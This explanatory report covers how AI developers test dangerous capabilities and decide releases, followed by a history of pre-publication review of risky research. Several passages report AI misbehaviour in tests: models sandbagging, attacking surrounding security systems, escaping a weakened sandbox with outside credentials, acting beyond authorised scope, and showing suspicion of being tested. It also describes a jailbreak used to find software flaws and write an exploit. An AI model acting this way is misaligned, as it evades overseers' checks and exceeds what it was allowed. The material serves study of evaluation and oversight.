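Developers can keep refusals from lowering a test score by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which they train to answer requests that the public version would refuse. This test is also realistic, since even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. That version fell well short of being able to do so, and the public version continued to refuse.

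Training a model not to refuse doesn't stop it from quietly giving poor answers. That training could also damage other skills, so testers need to check that the resulting "helpful-only" version does as well as the public one on harmless tasks.

Fine-tuning on the task itself can expose some sandbagging. Testers train the model on examples with correct answers and then test it on new problems of the same type. A large jump in its score after only a few examples suggests the model already had the ability, while a slow rise suggests it is learning something new. The method needs reliable examples, which are scarce for the most novel and dangerous tasks. It can also fail if the model learns to reproduce the examples without using its full ability on new problems.

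A safety margin allows for capabilities that testers failed to elicit. Suppose a developer would treat a score of 60% as dangerous, and its new model scores 50%. If someone later finds a set-up that adds 12 points, roughly the gain from larger budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, the score rises to 62%. If the developer's policy was to add safeguards at 45%, they would already be in place. Nobody knows in advance how large the margin should be. A developer could base it on how much earlier models improved after release, but that margin may be too small if newer models gain more from large budgets. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers can also treat a result as valid for only a limited time and specify when to test again.

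Testing a model during training can reveal suspicious changes, such as a biology score that suddenly falls while general ability keeps rising. Testers should then look for refusals, sandbagging or a broken test. These tests could miss a model that held back from the start or one whose hidden ability grew gradually. Very early versions may also be unable to follow the test's instructions. Some developers want to test a version from shortly before release, then use automatic measurements to confirm that later training changed little. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make cautious assumptions about the final version.

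Outside testers can catch mistakes a developer missed, but they need enough time and access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. The AI Security Institute says it may underestimate what models can do because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use the largest possible computing budget and doesn't always build special scaffolds. An outside team that copies a developer's prompts, tools and token limit will also copy any mistakes in them. A low score is more convincing when outside testers build their own set-up, try hard to raise the score and still can't.

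## How test results decide the release of a model

A developer has to decide what to do with a model even when the test results are uncertain. It may conclude that the model is below a capability threshold, might have crossed it, or has crossed it. The table shows the usual response to each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Release with the normal safeguards | Claude Sonnet 5, automated research |
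| Can't rule it out | Act as if the model had crossed the threshold | Claude Opus 4, CBRN weapons |
| Crossed | Strengthen the safeguards, restrict access to the dangerous functions, or withhold the model | GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks |

Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied less on yes-or-no verdicts and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview. The company now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models. When a new model is significantly more capable, it must discuss how that changes the findings of the last report.

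### Ruling out a threshold

A developer can conclude that a model is below a capability threshold by comparing it with a stronger model that also fell short. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 had not reached the company's automated-research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of that ability. This reasoning holds only if Anthropic was right that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold.

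Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with the biological safeguards it had already applied to other recent models. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. The company found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic thought they would limit the model's ability to replace a scarce expert.

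The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the verdict on Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.1 verdict was based mostly on the views of a small group of experts who questioned the model and found weaknesses in its strategic judgement and technical guidance. Only three experts assessed how much it could help with chemical weapons. In one automated design test, Anthropic limited the model to a million tokens, worth about $50, which may have been too few to show its full ability. The public evidence still suggests that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it leaves little margin for a stronger model.

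The wording of the threshold also matters. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Until May, the threshold's wording had covered help for expert-backed teams, and the same finding might have put Mythos 5 over it.

### Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold

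Precautionary classification means treating a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's test scores had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic therefore activated AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its policy at the time.

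In late 2025 OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cyberattacks. In February 2026 it first treated a model as having reached that threshold.

The case for precaution depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile when:

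*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 200 times as large as *C*, safeguards are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5%. Nobody can measure *L* reliably, but the formula shows why a developer might act on a small probability of very severe harm. A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution also doesn't have to wait for a slow laboratory trial.

The drawback of a precautionary label is that it gives outsiders little information about how capable the model is. A model that a developer "treats as High" could be just below the threshold or far above it, and once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out which. The developer will need that information when it considers the next higher threshold.

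### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went from precaution to a firm finding on Astra in 25 days. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. It had come to that conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring the model's chain of thought whenever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and testing.

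The test results therefore affected, weeks before the model's release, how OpenAI developed it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says Astra's early results and the Hugging Face breach together made this work more urgent. The company held back some large training runs and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once it had put new security requirements in place.

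By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra might have seen the flaws in ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI wrote a new test using 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

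OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough against malicious users and against a model that takes harmful actions without permission. It relied on trained refusals, classifiers and stricter limits for high-risk accounts to guard against malicious users. It also added monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task to guard against unauthorised actions.

It also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But the result depends on the scenario, since Astra did carry out unsanctioned attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulation.

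OpenAI decided that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to extend it to other defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. Crossing the company's highest threshold didn't prevent the release, but it made the decision depend much more on the safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the model continues, while a task run through the company's programming interface would stop.

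### Vetted access and false alarms

Anthropic releases some of its models in two versions. Fable is for the public, and Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, is for vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. These older models have weaker dangerous capabilities.

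Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It can later narrow this safety margin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests in November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

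Fewer blocks may mean that a classifier has become more accurate or that the company now accepts more risk. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. To check this, outsiders would need to know how often each version's safeguards blocked requests and how often attackers got past them.

Opus 5.5 has no unrestricted version. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead sends most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8 and plans to give verified security professionals broader access. Organisations whose biological research triggers the safeguards can apply to a separate verification programme.

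Vetted access can also help defenders prepare. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

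The first job of the UK's AI biosecurity lab is to build defences, so it won't replace the AI Security Institute as a tester of new models. The institute will get another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The lab will depend on companies for much of its support, which would be a more serious conflict of interest if the lab also judged whether those companies' models were safe to release.

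### When behaviour prevents a release

A developer may withhold a model for reasons other than a capability threshold. In September 2026, for example, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

A company can keep dangerous functions away from malicious people by vetting users. But vetting does little to prevent harm from a model that exceeds its instructions by itself, because the model could cause that harm while working for an honest user on an ordinary task.

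Anthropic looked for similar behaviour before it released Mythos 5.2 in November. It put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment) and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low.

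The new version expressed more suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, so some of the improvement might disappear outside a test. Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and outside tests. Its head of research products, Dianne Penn, said the company had tested the models for longer and with new types of evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

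### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to suspend it three days later because of a US export control order. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

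*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the US government's order to suspend access an escalation in the use of export controls on leading AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models.

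Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The order was therefore a response to evidence about the model's safeguards, not to a new capability score.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. However, Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. The comparison also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out a more serious jailbreak that nobody had found.

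Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. It also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the government's decision to security commitments. It isn't clear from the public record whether these commitments or the new classifier mattered more.

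Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, it has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
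- how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily someone else could find the technique

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A shared scale could make government action more predictable, but the companies drafting it also sell or host the models it would be used to judge. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

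### What outsiders can check

Outside testers make a release decision more credible if they see the model before release and can publish findings the developer dislikes. Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). They and the AI Security Institute also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But outside testing of one danger is no evidence about another. Anthropic published no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks before release, although it had let outsiders examine the risks of autonomous behaviour.

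An outside review can also show that a company's argument is too weak to support its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Although METR saw unpublished material, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. This finding doesn't mean the risk was high, and METR had no power to stop a release.

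Companies and evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the company removed proprietary information, preliminary analyses and details that could help attackers from the public version. A description of how to evade a classifier could help an attacker, but that is no reason to hide it from a vetted reviewer. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep evidence from the public, because secrecy about them mainly protects the company.

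SecureBio has reviewed an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's risk reports. A reviewer who can see all the evidence and ask follow-up questions can tell the public whether a report's conclusion is sound without revealing its hazardous details. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, so it matters who pays for the review and whether the company can edit it.

If developers published better reports, readers would not have to trust them as much. Epoch AI found that developers published too little information for readers to interpret the results of tests other than automatically graded question sets. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it state what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions, and they can use its three-page template. A developer that followed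 the standard could still make a bad decision, but readers would be more likely to find the mistake.

Reviewers also need to check that safeguards are running. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. The gap affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The setting that turned the classifiers off also stopped them from recording alerts, so nobody noticed that blocking had stopped.

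Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though Sonnet 5 could have missed some harmful content. Anthropic raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because it suspected that similar problems remained undiscovered.

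### What the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union had the broadest legal powers over model releases. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't set a pass mark for dangerous-capability tests, so the Commission would have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

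California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's own promises partly enforceable, but the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

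New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

Other limits are voluntary. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The change reduces the risk that a careful company stops while a less careful one continues, but weakens the commitment when competition is closest.

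Anthropic can still choose to delay a model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in late 2026 the company moved the first stage of training for its next leading model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test new models, and regulators could block internal training and use as well as public releases. A law that covered only releases would not address accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face breach.

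## How research has been reviewed before publication

Pre-publication review means assessing the risks of research before making it public. It differs from ordinary peer review, in which experts judge whether the work is sound and important. Governments, journals and companies have tried it in cryptography, virology, software security and AI. The reviewers had very different powers, and some started only after the research was finished and other scientists had heard about it.

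### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Cryptography is the science of making and breaking codes. Until the 1970s it was largely the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. University researchers then began to publish powerful new methods. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used.

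The first attempts to restrain these researchers relied on legal threats. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a letter to an engineering society before a 1977 symposium, warning that presenting certain papers might break arms export law. The writer turned out to be an NSA employee, although a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The society went ahead, and the government took no action.

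When George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied to patent an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or risk two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no reasons, end date or route of appeal. The office withdrew it in June 1978 after public protests.

In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects would seriously damage national security. The foundation funded both anyway. For the first, it required the researcher to report any results that might need to be classified and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. The second researcher's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated different terms. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when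 it sent them to other experts for comment.

A nine-member study group then looked for a compromise. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because none of them had a security clearance, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

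Under the system they proposed, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes or delay it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

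The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers started at the beginning of the 1980s. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and in both cases everyone accepted the solution. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found the procedure still in use, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to academic research. But *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, concluded that the voluntary system had failed and Congress needed to legislate.

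These verdicts partly reflect different ideas of success. The system avoided a fight with researchers and placed little burden on them. It is unclear from the public record how much secret knowledge it protected, because the count of 46 includes only papers that authors sent in. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. It also disliked reviewing papers that were under review at a journal, because copies were already circulating among the referees.

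Wallerstein warned against assuming that the model would work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject at least as well as they did. Biology is much larger. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund between 85,000 and 100,000 papers. If only one in a thousand needed a security review, that would still be 85 to 100 papers a year, about as many as the whole field of cryptography once produced, and somebody would first have to find them among the rest.

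A short delay was also of little use to the NSA, because governments keep code machines for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War. A 60-day delay gave officials time to decide whether to classify a paper, but not to replace the equipment it might expose.

### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu might behave in people. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. The NIH had funded both teams, which had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

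The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers while the government considered how to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

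Nobody found a workable way to do that. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The following month, the board examined revised versions that explained the results and their benefits more clearly. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

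The board became involved too late to have many options. The experiments were complete, and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. Once managed access proved impractical, the only choices were to publish everything or to publish much less than other scientists needed. The split vote shows that qualified people can disagree about whether to release a manuscript even when they have the same evidence.

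The delay had some effect outside the journals. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments, and the pause lasted about a year. In March the government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. It required agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded, so that they could deal with the risk before a manuscript was written.

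### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers routinely review dangerous findings before publication. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its developer privately and agrees to wait before publishing the details. The developer confirms the flaw, writes a patch to fix it, and sends the patch to users. The researcher then publishes the details so that other specialists can check the patch and learn from the mistake.

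Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown software flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If the developer issues a patch by then, the team waits another 30 days after the patch so that users can install it. The wait is much shorter if criminals are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

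A developer may prefer never to admit a flaw, and without a disclosure deadline it could keep asking for more time. The researcher keeps the right to publish and so has some power over a slow developer. However, if the developer misses the deadline, users are left exposed to a flaw that is now public.

Secrecy can also fail before the agreed date. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Several large companies prepared patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference in August, but they leaked after about two weeks. Many users had installed the patches by then, so even the shortened delay was worthwhile.

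Coordinated disclosure works best when one organisation can fix the problem for everyone. This can happen in biology in a few cases. In the Paraphrase Project, for example, Microsoft researchers told DNA suppliers about a weakness in their screening software before publishing it. Coordinated disclosure doesn't suit most biological findings, because the human body can't be patched the way software can. A vaccine may take months or years to develop, test and distribute, far longer than most authors would agree to wait.

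### GPT-2 and early rules for AI papers

AI developers first tried something similar with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and in November the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

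OpenAI was reviewing its own work and could have stopped or released everything at any time, but it did use the nine months to study the risks. Outside partners studied whether extremists could adapt the model and whether people believed its output. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. The small difference suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. OpenAI also built a program that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

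In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, two researchers from Brown University released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They had no access to OpenAI's weights and worked from its published description of the method. Withholding a model while publishing its method delays only those who lack the money or skill to reproduce it.

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Many authors had no training in predicting social effects, and theorists often wrote that the question did not apply to them. In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with a checklist that covers possible harms and matters such as reproducibility.

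Later versions of the checklist also include a question about what safeguards authors have put in place for models and datasets with a high risk of misuse. Authors must complete the checklist, but they may answer "no" if they give a reason. The checklist gets researchers to consider misuse, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which the conference would reject a paper.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations for responsible publication, two for each of three groups:

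- Researchers should disclose more about their work and discuss its possible downstream consequences.
- Research leaders should review those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should include the consequences in peer review and create a separate process for papers that raise serious risks.

The advice to review projects earlier addresses the problem the bird flu board faced. But the recommendations are not binding, and they leave each institution to decide what counts as a serious risk.

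### What made review work

The table compares the parts of each review that affected its result.

| Case | What the reviewers examined | Who reviewed it | Deadline | What happened during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Papers in areas the NSA chose after consulting technical societies | The NSA, with an appeal committee on which its appointees were a minority | Prompt return, with no fixed date | Authors and the NSA could agree on changes |
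| Bird flu | Two finished manuscripts | A government advisory board | None | Authors revised the papers and the government wrote new oversight rules |
| Software flaws | A specific flaw in a specific product | The product's developer | Usually 90 days at Project Zero | The developer wrote a patch and users installed it |
| GPT-2 | One model in several sizes | OpenAI, with research partners | None | Partners studied misuse and OpenAI built a detector |
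| NeurIPS statements | Every paper submitted | Peer reviewers, with an ethics review for some papers | The conference's timetable | No protective work, and authors could post the paper online meanwhile |

Software disclosure has the best record because people can usually agree on whether a flaw exists and whether a patch removes it. Reviewers of a broader impact statement had no comparable test for judging what unknown people might do with an idea years later, so two reviewers could reasonably give opposite answers.

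Trust mattered most when review was voluntary. Cryptographers had resisted secrecy orders, but some sent their papers to the NSA once they could appeal its advice and were free to ignore it. The NSA also had the expertise to judge their work. Reviewers who don't understand the papers they read are likely to either approve everything or object to anything unfamiliar, which gives authors little reason to cooperate.

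A deadline protects authors from a reviewer who never decides, but it reduces risk only if someone uses the time to prepare. Ninety days helps a software company but does almost nothing for an agency whose code machines will stay in service for 30 years. A review of AI or biology papers would therefore need to set the delay for each finding according to who could prepare and how quickly. These few cases come from very different fields, so they can't show how much any one feature contributed.

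### The American policy of July 2026

Current US rules focus on whether dangerous biological research takes place at all. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July, replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, along with the oversight described in policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Unlike the older rules, which relied mainly on lists, the new policy can apply to any biological agent, depending on the risk.

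The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could also have significant negative consequences for society:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life)
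- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or has been eradicated

Wain-Hobson writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these categories go back to the Fink Report, an American report from 2004. He reads the ban as covering experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. If he is right, the government would today refuse to fund the work whose publication it debated in 2011.

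Research that could lead to one of the outcomes may still receive funding after a review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into this group. If it might, the scientist and an expert panel at the university initially analyze its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the scientist and panel write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and both go to a new national review body.

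This body is to include officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, biosecurity and law enforcement. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but it is more independent of the researchers than of the government, because federal agencies set it up and the funding agency makes the final decision. The body will publish a yearly report on its recommendations and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared harmless.

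A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research must stop the work and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also hold a university responsible for a violation by its staff. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false certifications could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements.

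The penalties have less force over research without federal funding. Universities that receive federal life-science money must also check their privately funded projects and report the risky ones, but the government only encourages organisations that receive none to follow similar procedures. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law.

### Computational work and publication

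The policy largely exempts purely computational research, such as developing a biological design model or using one to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent in a laboratory. A team could therefore publish the weights of a powerful genome model without review under this policy, but a laboratory that wanted federal money to build one of the model's riskier designs would need a review.

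The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. The administration had warned in July 2025 that AI could help malicious people synthesise harmful pathogens, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out, but it chose to monitor the technology before restricting it. This spares many harmless projects from paperwork. It also leaves design models and datasets unrestricted, and these are the hardest outputs to withdraw because they can spread without anybody handling a pathogen.

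The policy covers how results are communicated mainly through funding conditions. A plan for reducing risks can include controls on sharing information, or a promise to alert a journal before submitting a manuscript. A scientist who accepted such a condition and ignored it could lose the grant. The policy's definition of harmful consequences also includes information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, so the review body can consider what a finding would teach other people.

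The policy does not require journals to review anything, but they "should consider" setting up procedures for potentially dangerous research and could examine such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks authors to identify this research, they must describe the precautions they took and say whether their institution reviewed the work. Universities must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy has no procedure for deciding which findings would do so. The Constitution would also limit the government's power to forbid publication outright.

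### Waiting for the agencies' guidance

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that scientists can't yet tell how strictly agencies will apply the rules, and that some fear the vague wording will confuse researchers. Much depends on guidance that each agency has to write. One section of the policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Another gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance. The national review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026.

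NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance from NIH within the 120-day limit. It also confirmed that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. A week after the deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list included NIH notices from 13 and 16 November on other subjects, so its editors would probably have noticed guidance from NIH. Other agencies may have issued guidance that the list did not include.

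The delay shows that a deadline can fail when nothing happens automatically once it passes. Project Zero publishes after 90 days whether or not the developer is ready. Under the American policy, flagged projects stay suspended if an agency misses its deadline, so the researchers bear the consequences.

### Journals and preprint servers

Many life-science journals can review a paper for security risks as well as quality. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefit. *Nature* and its sister journals ask life-science authors to declare dual-use hazards on a standard form, and their editors can consult security specialists. The editor makes the decision, and a rejected author can submit the paper to a journal with less security screening.

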